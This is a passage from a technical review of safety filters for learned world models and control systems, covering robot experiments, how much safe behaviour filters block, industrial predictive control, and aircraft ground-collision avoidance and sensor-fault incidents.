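where ε is a threshold and κ a positive scaling constant. A prediction with u above ε therefore counts as a failure, just like a visible accident. Because the value function looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not help entering unfamiliar territory. Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on held-out trajectories. In the test without failures in the training data, UNISafe recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43 per cent.

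They also simulated an arm that had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three while leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 runs that ended in each outcome.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Plain latent filter | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as uncertainty | 54 | 18 | 28 |

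The policy without a filter had again been trained with a penalty for failures. UNISafe halved that policy's failure rate, to one run in five. In the last row, a filter that treats every noisy outcome as unfamiliar often prevents the robot from finishing, which is why it matters to distinguish the two. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the plain filter.

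The conformal guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the complete filter is not guaranteed to prevent every failure. Reinforcement learning only approximates the value function, and the world model can be wrong even about familiar situations. The ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect its real uncertainty. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances.

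### Correcting the model from its observed errors

Disagreement within an ensemble can also shrink as a prediction gets worse. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of latent model used in Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement-learning system. Disagreement reflected local uncertainty but did not reliably track the error that builds up over a long imagined trajectory. They found evidence that such trajectories drift towards well-known regions of the latent space, where the networks' predictions agree even though the real system is in a different state.

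Cao and Bansal (2026) produced a simpler case of confident error in *When World Models Lie*. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty estimate was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle. Huriot and colleagues' adaptive filter also failed, because its successive value estimates were wrong but agreed with each other.

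Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows next:

1. The filter measures the distance between the predicted latent and the latent computed from the new image.
2. The adaptive conformal rule turns recent distances into a radius, up to a fixed maximum.
3. The filter searches all latents within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
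4. If that value is too low, the backup policy takes over.

When the car entered the slippery zone, the distance rose sharply, and the filter steered away from the obstacle in time.

On a real robot arm, they replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs covered four filters and three conditions, with 20 successful and 20 failed recordings for each combination. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while the other two prevented few. When the camera images arrived ten frames late, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

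Results were more mixed in a simulated task where the arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the model was deliberately mismatched with the simulator, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the arm stalled, while Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often.

Their theorem limits the share of steps on which the model's error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the hardware tests, this share is at most 45 per cent plus 17/T over T steps, with at least 75 per cent probability. For a run of 100 steps, the limit is 62 per cent. This bound is too loose to predict much about any particular throw. It also assumes that new trajectories resemble the calibration data, but the filter's own interventions can make them differ. The method becomes more cautious only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it would react too late for a car that first meets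 ice within its stopping distance.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a safety filter that guards against the worst plausible prediction of a world model. When a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, for example, the result depends on how much oil is on the spatula, which the camera may not show. A plain latent filter evaluates an average or sampled prediction and can miss the case in which the egg flips. Seo and Bajcsy search for the worst case, but only among predictions close to the world model's learned distribution, and they exclude unfamiliar latents. Without these limits, the search would find unrealistic failures and the filter would block nearly every action. In their hardware tests of safety filtering, the method reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent.

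### Hazards that the images do not show

All these methods fail if the latent contains no information about the hazard. For example, Cao and Bansal measure prediction error as the difference between two latents, so a change that the encoder does not capture produces no error. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that information sufficient for a task may not be sufficient for safety. Two situations can have the same expected reward yet require different actions to avoid an accident.

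Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a safety filter on a robot holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With colour and infrared cameras, it did so in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

Accuracy understated how much less useful colour images were than infrared for judging whether the wax was overheating. A classifier was correct 87 per cent of the time with colour images and 97 per cent with infrared, but most of the images showed safe conditions, so a classifier could score well while missing many dangerous cases. Colour images removed only 22 per cent of the uncertainty about safety, compared with 80 per cent for infrared.

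The same team then had the robot tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A colour camera can show a spill but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model gave a spill probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

The researchers partly solved the wax problem by training the world model to predict infrared images from colour images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with only a colour camera. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but the camera could not measure temperature, so the filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the infrared version.

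In the rice experiment, conformal calibration set the highest spill probability at which the filter would allow a movement. The limit was 2 per cent for the colour-only model and 24 per cent for the model with touch. With a full bottle, both filters then spilled in 14 per cent of trials, close to the 12 per cent target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed pouring in 18 per cent of trials and the filter with touch in 60 per cent. Calibration had controlled the risk by blocking safe movements that the camera could not distinguish from dangerous ones. Mootz and colleagues quantify this effect with a measure of overlap between safe and unsafe latents.

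### Unstable motions that training can discard

An encoder can also discard information that its input does contain. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to predict the next latent instead of the next image. Prediction would be trivial if every image had the same latent, so training usually includes a second loss term that keeps the latents of different images spread out.

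Suppose a machine's state has two parts. One halves at every step, and the other grows by 10 per cent unless the controller corrects it. If the encoder keeps only the shrinking part, the model can predict the next latent perfectly, and scaling that part can spread the latents out as required. Both training terms are then at their minimum, but, as in the earlier example, the latent contains no information about the dangerous growth. Toso and colleagues prove that a controller using only the latent can stabilise a linear system if and only if the encoder keeps every part of the state that doesn't die out on its own.

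The proof shows only that training can end this way. In experiments on a simulated cart balancing a pole, a standard linear controller built from a plain JEPA model failed in all ten trials. With the same kind of model, however, sampling-based planning always succeeded, and gradient-based planning succeeded in at least nine of ten trials. The latents must therefore have contained enough information to balance the pole, even though the model's linear approximation was poor.

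Planning also worked poorly on a simulated two-legged walker. With plain JEPA models, a sampling-based planner moved the walker forward by less than 0.7 metres on average, compared with 14.4 metres when it planned with the simulator itself.

As a remedy, Toso and colleagues train a further network to reconstruct the whole action sequence from the first and last latents. Their theorem shows that if the reconstruction is exact in a linear system with sufficiently varied actions, the encoder cannot discard anything that those actions can change. With this remedy, the linear controller succeeded ten times out of ten and the walker moved 9.2 metres. But the theorem covers only what the robot's own actions can influence, so the encoder could still discard the position of a pedestrian who walks independently of the robot.

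### A guardrail cost tested in a JEPA planner

The experiment closest to LeCun's proposal tested JEPA-Shield, the parking planner that Kim and colleagues calibrated on recorded driving. JEPA-Shield uses LeWorldModel, a JEPA that LeCun helped to develop. Kim and colleagues ran 96 simulated scenarios with overhead images for each of three setups: a car, a tractor-trailer, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real car park. They counted an episode as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed.

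One planner in the comparison used a guardrail cost. A network predicted the vehicle's clearance from obstacles along each imagined trajectory, and the planner added a large penalty to any plan with negative predicted clearance. With this penalty, 36.5 per cent of episodes were unsafe with the car, 41.7 per cent with the tractor-trailer and 12.5 per cent in the photorealistic setting.

JEPA-Shield converts the imagined latents into physical positions and uses another network to mark unsafe areas in the current image. It surrounds each predicted path with a calibrated tube that allows for error in the motion prediction. A plan is acceptable only if the whole tube avoids the unsafe areas and the vehicle could still brake safely to a stop. The planner applies this check to every candidate and to the final averaged plan. None of the 288 episodes was unsafe.

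The table also includes two versions with parts removed. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of successful episodes.

| Planner | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on learned clearance | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 | 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% |
| JEPA-Shield without the shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 | 34.4% for the tractor-trailer |
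| JEPA-Shield without the calibrated tube | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 | Some for the car and the tractor-trailer |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 | None |

Predicting physical positions greatly improved parking, but without the shield about a third of tractor-trailer episodes were still unsafe. The tube mattered because a small error in the angle between tractor and trailer can move the back of the trailer a long way. The full version also parked successfully most often, so there was no trade-off between safety and parking success here.

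The result is evidence against this particular guardrail cost, but it doesn't separate the effect of using a penalty from the effect of poor clearance predictions. If the network predicts positive clearance for a plan that leads to a collision, a hard constraint would allow the plan too. Kim and colleagues also used only one penalty weight. A fairer test of penalties would apply one to the calibrated tube and vary its weight.

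If the 288 episodes were independent and typical of later use, the true rate of unsafe episodes could still be about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For each task separately, the limit is about 3 per cent. Besides excluding replanning and requiring plans that resemble the recorded driving, the theorem behind the tubes assumes that:

- a safe braking plan exists at the start;
- the obstacles do not move;
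- the map of unsafe areas is never too optimistic, since the calibration covers only errors in predicted motion.

The guarantee also holds only at intervals of 0.2 seconds, and the vehicle can travel up to 30 centimetres in between. The supporting networks needed more than 12,000 simulated episodes per task, labelled with true positions and unsafe areas. These labels are available for parking, but nobody can supply coordinates for every way a bag might spill.

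In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) keep the safety check in the latent space, which also suits tasks such as moving a rope. Their planner calibrates a region around each predicted latent that should contain the real one, and combines these regions into a tube. Every latent in the tube must pass a learned safety classifier, whose threshold is also calibrated. The tube must also stay in the part of the latent space covered by the calibration data. They report that their planner was safer and completed tasks more successfully than other world-model planners, in tests that included real robots.

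Nath and colleagues' requirement to stay among familiar latents would not by itself catch a hallucination like the jumping car, because the false prediction was a familiar latent. Their planner may do better than a check on single latents, since its state also records how much the latent has just changed, and a sudden jump could stand out. The probability guarantee still assumes that errors during planning resemble those in the calibration data. To support this assumption, they calibrate on runs with varied starting points and goals, but the planner's search could still favor plans whose outcomes the model predicts wrongly.

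## Measurements of how much safe behaviour filters block

To judge a filter, researchers have to measure both the failures it prevents and its conservatism, the amount of safe behaviour it blocks. For example, a filter that always brakes prevents a car from hitting a wall, but also from driving anywhere.

### Measures that can disagree

Conservatism can mean any of these quantities:

- the share of safe actions the filter refuses;
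- the share of tasks the machine leaves unfinished;
- the return (total reward) the controller loses;
- the share of time the filter spends overriding the controller;
- the volume of the safe set that the filter gives up.

A filter can score well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s², but its filter is designed for braking at only 4 m/s². Over all distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s, the filter excludes only about 4 per cent of the safe set. But it overrides every driver who approaches a wall at 20 m/s and waits until the last safe moment to brake.

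The share of time a filter spends overriding is especially hard to interpret. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) describes a filter for a system that a pilot and an automatic assistant control together. In four fault scenarios, the filter was active 67 to 100 per cent of the time, yet the tracking error stayed within 14 per cent of what the pilot achieved alone. Without the filter, the faults increased the error by 8 to 77 per cent. Frequent overriding was useful here because much of what the filter overrode was faulty.

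The size of a filter's corrections matters as well as how often it intervenes. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) studied 83 people in a racing simulator. A filter that intervened gradually was active 30.3 per cent of the time, against 19.7 per cent for one that took over at the last moment. But the gradual filter changed the drivers' inputs less on average (0.184 against 0.305), and its drivers felt more in control.

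Unfinished tasks and lost return should be measured against the best controller that always stays safe, but researchers rarely know how well that controller would do. In Huriot and colleagues' harder driving task, the car reached an average of 5.92 goals per run without a filter, 1.16 with a fixed-threshold filter and 0.80 to 1.32 with an adaptive one. The backup policy was in control for 42 to 46 per cent of the steps. However, the unfiltered car spent 287 of its 1,000 steps in states that the learned value function classed as unsafe, so it may have reached some of its goals by driving dangerously.

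### Where conservatism comes from

Filters can block safe behaviour when they assume a worst-case bound on disturbances, which removed more than half of the usable positions in the earlier tube example. They also do so when their safe set is smaller than the true one. The predictive filter, for example, rejected a car at 10 m/s on a clear road because its horizon was too short. Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures can also make a filter too restrictive. UNISafe does this, and it left more runs unfinished than a plain latent filter.

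A filter that searches for a safe plan can also block an action because it didn't find one that exists. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) limits this risk for a filter that samples N possible continuations of the proposed action and intervenes if none is safe. If

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1),

then an intervention means, with probability at least 1 − β, that no more than a share ε of the continuations the sampler could draw are safe. For ε = 5 per cent and β = 1 per cent, the filter needs 225 samples. It can still block an action that has a safe continuation if the sampler rarely draws that continuation.

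With filters that use world models, poor representations and strict error levels are further sources.

### The overlap of a latent

If an encoder maps a safe and an unsafe situation to the same latent, a filter has to treat both alike. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues measure how often this happens in recorded data. Exact matches almost never occur in a continuous latent, so they group similar latents and actions into cells. They define overlap as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe transition.

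Suppose the data contain 100 safe and 10 unsafe transitions in four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 5 |

Cells B, C and D are mixed and contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 60 per cent. A filter that makes one decision per cell must block all three to stop every unsafe transition, which also blocks 60 per cent of the safe ones. If it is allowed to miss one unsafe transition in ten, it can accept cell B and block only 30 per cent of the safe transitions.

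The general proof follows the same steps. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe transitions. A filter that blocks every unsafe transition must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. Dividing this sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum, so the lower bound cannot be raised.

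The overlap depends on cell size. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. It is therefore a way to compare latents at the same resolution. It does not limit how well a trained classifier can perform if that classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

### Three latents in one maze

Mootz and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation where a planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped maze. A block sits at a random position and is visible only in the camera images. Each action consists of five pushes. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

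The study compared three latents. The planner latent comes from a world model trained without safety labels. The jointly trained latent comes from the same kind of model, also trained to predict those labels. The safety latent comes from a separate, smaller encoder trained only on the labels. The study trained a classifier on each latent and used conformal calibration to limit acceptance to 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

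The table gives percentages. "Block hazards accepted" is the share of unsafe actions accepted among those that were unsafe only because of the block.

| Filter input | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner latent | 96–97 | 30 | 15 | 39 | 1 | 3 |
| Jointly trained latent | 94–96 | 32 | 12 | 32 | 0 | 1 |
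| Safety latent | 44–46 | 16 | 3 | 72 | 6 | 1 |
| Full state | – | 26 | – | 74 | 3 | 0 |
| No filter | – | – | – | 72 | 37 | 11 |

The safety latent had the lowest overlap, and its filter blocked about half as many safe actions as the filters for the other two latents. With it, the planner reached as many goals as with no filter and made far fewer contacts. The other two filters left the ball short of its goal, without any contact, in 61 and 68 per cent of episodes.

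The filter on the planner latent blocked some safe actions and allowed some unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner latent never distinguished the two scenes, whereas the filter on the safety latent did so in 86 per cent of pairs. The planner-latent filter still met the 2 per cent limit on average over all hazards because it detected most dangers from the walls, but its miss rate for the block was much higher.

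Even with complete information, filters refused many more safe actions when the limit on the share of unsafe actions they could accept was stricter. The table shows the percentage of safe actions refused at each limit.

| Filter input | 0.2% limit | 1% limit | 2% limit | 5% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 60.0 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 16.3 | 5.0 |
| Planner latent | 66.8 | 40.2 | 30.2 | 19.5 | 4.1 |
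| Safety latent | 28.0 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 |

The steep rise is a result of the calibration procedure, which used 598 unsafe actions. At the 0.2 per cent limit, the threshold is the score of the unsafe action that the classifier rated safest, so a single badly misrated action can make the filter refuse most safe actions. At the 20 per cent limit, the threshold comes from the unsafe action rated 119th safest.

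The full state includes the block's position, so a perfect classifier given the full state would reject no safe actions. The trained classifier that received the full state still rejected more safe actions than the one that received the safety latent. At least part of the conservatism therefore came from imperfect training rather than missing information.

All these results come from one maze and one world model, with only one training run for each of the first two latents. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2 per cent guarantee does not cover the actions a planner proposes.

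### When a filter costs nothing

Hsu and colleagues showed that the least restrictive filter does not reduce the best planner's performance. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) similarly prove, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, that a reinforcement learning policy trained with such a filter can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. They call the filter perfect because it leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every other action with a safe one.

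Let φ(s, a) be the action the filter executes when the policy proposes a in state s. With the filter in place, the best achievable value satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] },

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state. For the best policy that chooses only safe actions, the equation is

V(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }.

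A perfect filter can execute every safe action and no others, so both maxima are over the same set of actions and the equations have the same solution.

Suppose the safe actions in some state are braking at 3, 4 or 5 m/s², with long-run values of 10, 8 and 6. A policy can still achieve 10 with a filter that blocks only unsafe actions. If the filter also blocks braking at 3 m/s², the policy can achieve at most 8, even with further training.

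The theorem assumes that training starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. The policy must also train and operate with the same filter. The hardest condition to meet is having a perfect filter, which nobody can compute for most robots. The maze results do not contradict the theorem, because those filters blocked safe actions and the planner had not trained with them.

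Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car. In one task the car had to reach a goal while avoiding pillars and walls, and in the other it had to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled square. The first filter checked a learned safety value. The second simulated a backup policy to check whether it could bring the car to a safe stop within 100 steps. Over five training runs per task, the second filter had no violations, and the first had fewer violations than either of two standard methods without a filter. With either filter, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

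These experiments support the theorem's practical implication when the machine can stop safely and the filter has an accurate simulator. They provide less evidence about filters that use learned models or about machines that cannot stop, such as aircraft in flight.

The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly a policy learns. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If a car must brake at 4 m/s² or more, proposals of 0, 2 and 3.9 m/s² all lead to braking at 4 and earn the same reward, so the learner gets no signal that 3.9 was nearly enough.

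This loss of information was most harmful when the learning algorithm treated the filter as part of the policy and calculated gradients through it. Several such training runs failed to converge. Adding a penalty proportional to the size of each correction often helped, but a large penalty reduced performance on a pendulum. Penalties also slightly reduced one algorithm's performance in a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles.

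### Chattering near the boundary

A filter can also harm performance by chattering, or switching rapidly near the boundary. According to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), most filters can only accept an action or override it.

*The Space-Time Transform* (2026) lists gearbox fatigue, heat and structural resonance among the effects of chattering on real robots. Chattering can also undermine the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig point out in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) that engineers may not have measured the model's error under such rapid input changes, so the error may exceed the bound assumed in the filter's design.

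Their remedy is to minimise corrections over several future steps instead of only the next one. They tested it on a small drone whose controller tried to fly beyond a position limit. Looking ten steps ahead reduced the oscillation near the limit from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The largest correction fell by about a third, but the number of corrected steps rose from 76 to 194 out of 497, so the smoother filter was more conservative when measured by how often it overrode the controller.

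Another approach directly penalises rapid changes in the input. It corrected the drone on 299 steps, and in simulation it altered fast movements that were already safe. Smoothing the measurements before they reach the filter can be much worse. In a simulation in *The Space-Time Transform*, this eliminated chattering, but no run stayed safe, and the system overshot its boundary by an average of 176 metres. The smoothing had removed the control input from the safety condition, so the filter could no longer affect the result.

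### Ways to block less, and their risks

Engineers can replace a worst-case bound with one learned from data. If a filter assumes that a car's brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² and data raise this bound to 4.8, the filter can let the car continue at 20 m/s until it is 42 metres from the wall instead of 50. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) learns such bounds with a Gaussian process and then recalculates the safe set. But, as with the usual Gaussian-process bands, the chosen probability applies to each state separately, not to all states at once. If the car meets ice, the less cautious filter leaves it less room to stop.

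A longer planning horizon lets a predictive filter accept more actions. The filter that rejected a car at 10 m/s needed 40 steps instead of 30 to find a plan that stopped the car. The additional steps take more computation and give prediction errors longer to build up. The ten-step version, which looks further ahead to reduce chattering, also took about 60 per cent longer to solve in simulation. It has to predict what the controller will do next, which is difficult if the controller is a person.

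Adaptive margins can shrink when predictions are accurate and grow when they are not, but the resulting filter is not always less conservative. In Huriot and colleagues' simpler driving task, under training conditions, the adaptive filter used its backup policy on 22 of about 600 steps, compared with 10 for the fixed threshold, and eliminated the remaining unsafe steps. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that an adaptive margin for cruise control raised the number of safe episodes from 144 to 161 out of 180. The risk in Huriot and colleagues' method is that a long run of accurate predictions can reduce the margin to zero just before conditions change.

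Minimizing each correction does not necessarily help the machine finish its task. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compares several responses to an unsafe command at the same margin. Retreating from the hazard preserved substantially more task success than holding still. Two methods that changed the command as little as possible left considerably more hazard without measurably improving task success, probably because a small correction can keep the robot's load close to the boundary.

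## Records from aircraft, cars and chemical plants

In the maze experiments, when a filter refused too many safe actions, the only consequence was that a ball didn't reach its goal. In a refinery or an aircraft, people can switch off a safety mechanism that gets in their way. Protection also fails in deployed systems when engineers deliberately allow a controller to break a limit, or when a controller enforces the right limit using false sensor data.

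Most of the systems in these records used hand-built models or simple linear models fitted to planned tests. An accident report can explain a failure in more detail than most experiments, but it can't show how often such failures happen unless someone also counts the hours of operation without failure. Investigators choose accidents for their severity, and a filter that prevents a crash or blocks a safe action may leave no public record.

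### Limits that a plant controller may break

Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, used figures from vendors to count more than 4,600 MPC installations by 1999. About two-thirds of those with a known industry were in oil refining. The largest installation controlled 603 outputs (measured results such as temperatures) by adjusting 283 inputs (such as valve openings). The survey did not count violated limits or accidents.

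Most of these controllers used linear models that were, strictly speaking, learned from plant data, but the data came from careful experiments. Engineers moved each input 8 to 15 times and recorded the response, in tests that lasted up to 5 to 15 days. Operators could intervene to avoid critical situations but were not allowed to make correlated moves. This rule helps prevent the problem in Kushwaha and Biron's quadrotor data, where the actions depended so closely on the state that the fitted model reversed the effect of one motor.

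Every product in the survey treats limits on inputs as hard constraints. The controller chooses the inputs, so it can always keep a valve between fully closed and fully open. But a large disturbance can push an output, such as a temperature, past its limit whatever the valve positions, and a hard constraint on that output would then leave the optimisation without a solution.

Hard output limits can also make some processes unstable. In a boiler, for example, adding cold water can briefly lower the water level before raising it. If the level is already at its lower limit, a controller that must prevent even a brief dip will cut the water supply when it should add more water.

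Most products in Qin and Badgwell's survey softened output limits, usually with a quadratic penalty, which allows small violations even when they are avoidable. One used an exact penalty instead. Qin and Badgwell also report that as controllers grew, engineers found it increasingly hard to express all their requirements as weights in a single objective. Some vendors began to rank limits by priority.

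Suppose that after a disturbance, a valve must be at least 80 per cent open to keep the pressure below its limit, but at most 60 per cent open to keep the product within specification. If the penalties are quadratic in the valve's distance from these two values, the results are:

| Method | Valve opening | Shortfall for pressure | Excess for product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 70% | 10 points | 10 points |
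| Pressure weighted 9 to 1 | 78% | 2 points | 18 points |
| Pressure ranked first | 80% | None | 20 points |

When the limits are ranked, the controller solves the pressure problem first, then gets the best result it can for the product without worsening the pressure result. The engineer has to decide which limit matters more, but not by how much.

Softening constraints remains common. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) softens most inequality constraints so that the controller always has a solution. It also tightens the limits in the model to help the real system stay within the original ones. A soft limit in a plant's MPC is rarely the last protection against an accident, because plants usually have separate alarms and automatic shutdown systems. Industrial use is therefore good evidence that soft constraints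 are practical, but much weaker evidence that they are enough on their own where a violation would be catastrophic.

Methods that explicitly allow for model error have spread less widely. Only one of the packages that Qin and Badgwell surveyed tuned itself automatically for the worst expected error, while the others relied on simulated tests. In a survey by the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019), about two-thirds of respondents said MPC had a high impact in industry, but only about a quarter said the same of robust control.

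### Controllers that people switch off

Operators may turn off an MPC controller whenever they do not understand its actions, and sometimes leave it off for the rest of a shift, according to Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues in *Model Predictive Control in Industry*. In their example, a paper machine has two moisture targets, and one of its two steam supplies has reached its limit. The controller lets the first moisture reading drift off target to bring the second closer. An operator used to simpler controllers may see this as an overreaction.

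Two of the products in Qin and Badgwell's survey also switched themselves off immediately if a critical sensor failed. This works in a plant because simpler controllers underneath continue to regulate individual flows and temperatures. However, most products detected only complete sensor failures. If a thermometer reads 5 degrees too low, a controller can hold the reading at the limit while the real temperature is 5 degrees above it.

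### An aircraft filter that puts collision avoidance last

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began to use on F-16 fighters in 2014, closely resembles a safety filter with one fixed backup policy. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a collision is imminent, an autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents an open-source version, lists the requirements in order of priority:

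1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its own orientation data, for example, it inhibits itself so that it does not steer the aircraft into the ground.
2. Do not interfere. The system must stay inactive unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

The order reflects experience with earlier warning systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore systems that often gave false warnings, or turned them off entirely. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. To develop criteria for a nuisance, the system's designers used a version that lets the pilot trigger the recovery. The moment pilots choose to trigger it can help show when an automatic recovery would seem premature.

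A filter that waits until the last moment to intervene needs a strong backup manoeuvre. In a fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020, the pilot became disoriented at night, and at one point the aircraft was descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) estimates that an immediate pull-up would have used about 600 metres of height at seven times the force of gravity, and about 1,100 to 1,200 metres at four times. A filter that relied on the gentler pull-up would have to intervene at almost twice the height.

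This aircraft had no automatic ground avoidance, only a warning function that relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage. The altimeter cannot measure height when the aircraft is in an extreme attitude. The investigators concluded that the pilot would have received no warning from the function during the dive, when one was needed.

It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have prevented the crash. The aircraft had lost its GPS signal, and the pilot was trying to realign the navigation system in flight. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a terrain map, so it might have inhibited itself under the rule to do no harm.

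### Counting the saves

In development tests, Auto GCAS carried out 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If those pull-ups were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. By 2016, the software was on more than 600 F-16s and the Air Force had credited it with four saves.

The count had risen to 10 aircraft and 11 pilots by July 2020, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. AFRL's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, quotes a forecast by the F-35 programme office that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the F-35 fleet's service life.

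Counting an event as a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. The evidence is strong in two F-16 cases, in which pilots who had lost consciousness woke during the automatic pull-up and helped to complete it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that the pilots' actions alone would have come too late.

It is less clear whether the system saved an F-22, another fighter that carries it, in a 2016 incident. The aircraft was about 470 metres above the sea and descending at 48 metres a second when the system sounded a warning, and the pilot recovered before the automatic pull-up began. The Safety Center counts this among three F-22 saves, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of the three definite, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022).

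Crashes are easier to count than saves, and the F-16's crash record supports Auto GCAS. According to AFRL, ground collisions have caused about half of all F-16 losses and 75 per cent of pilot deaths. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had no ground collisions in more than eight years after the system's introduction. This record and the individual saves are the best operating evidence here that a filter can prevent deaths. The evidence would be stronger if it included flight hours and counts of unwanted pull-ups and of the times the system inhibited itself.

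Only about two-thirds of F-16s had the system in 2022, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. The Air Force was still expanding and upgrading it in 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

### Correct limits, false measurements

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising west of Australia when its flight-control computers suddenly pushed the nose down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers. The computers were protecting the aircraft against an excessive angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which can make a wing lose lift. The real angle was normal. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, found that one of three data units had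 begun to send false spikes in the angle-of-attack data.

FlightGlobal reported that the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds but threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

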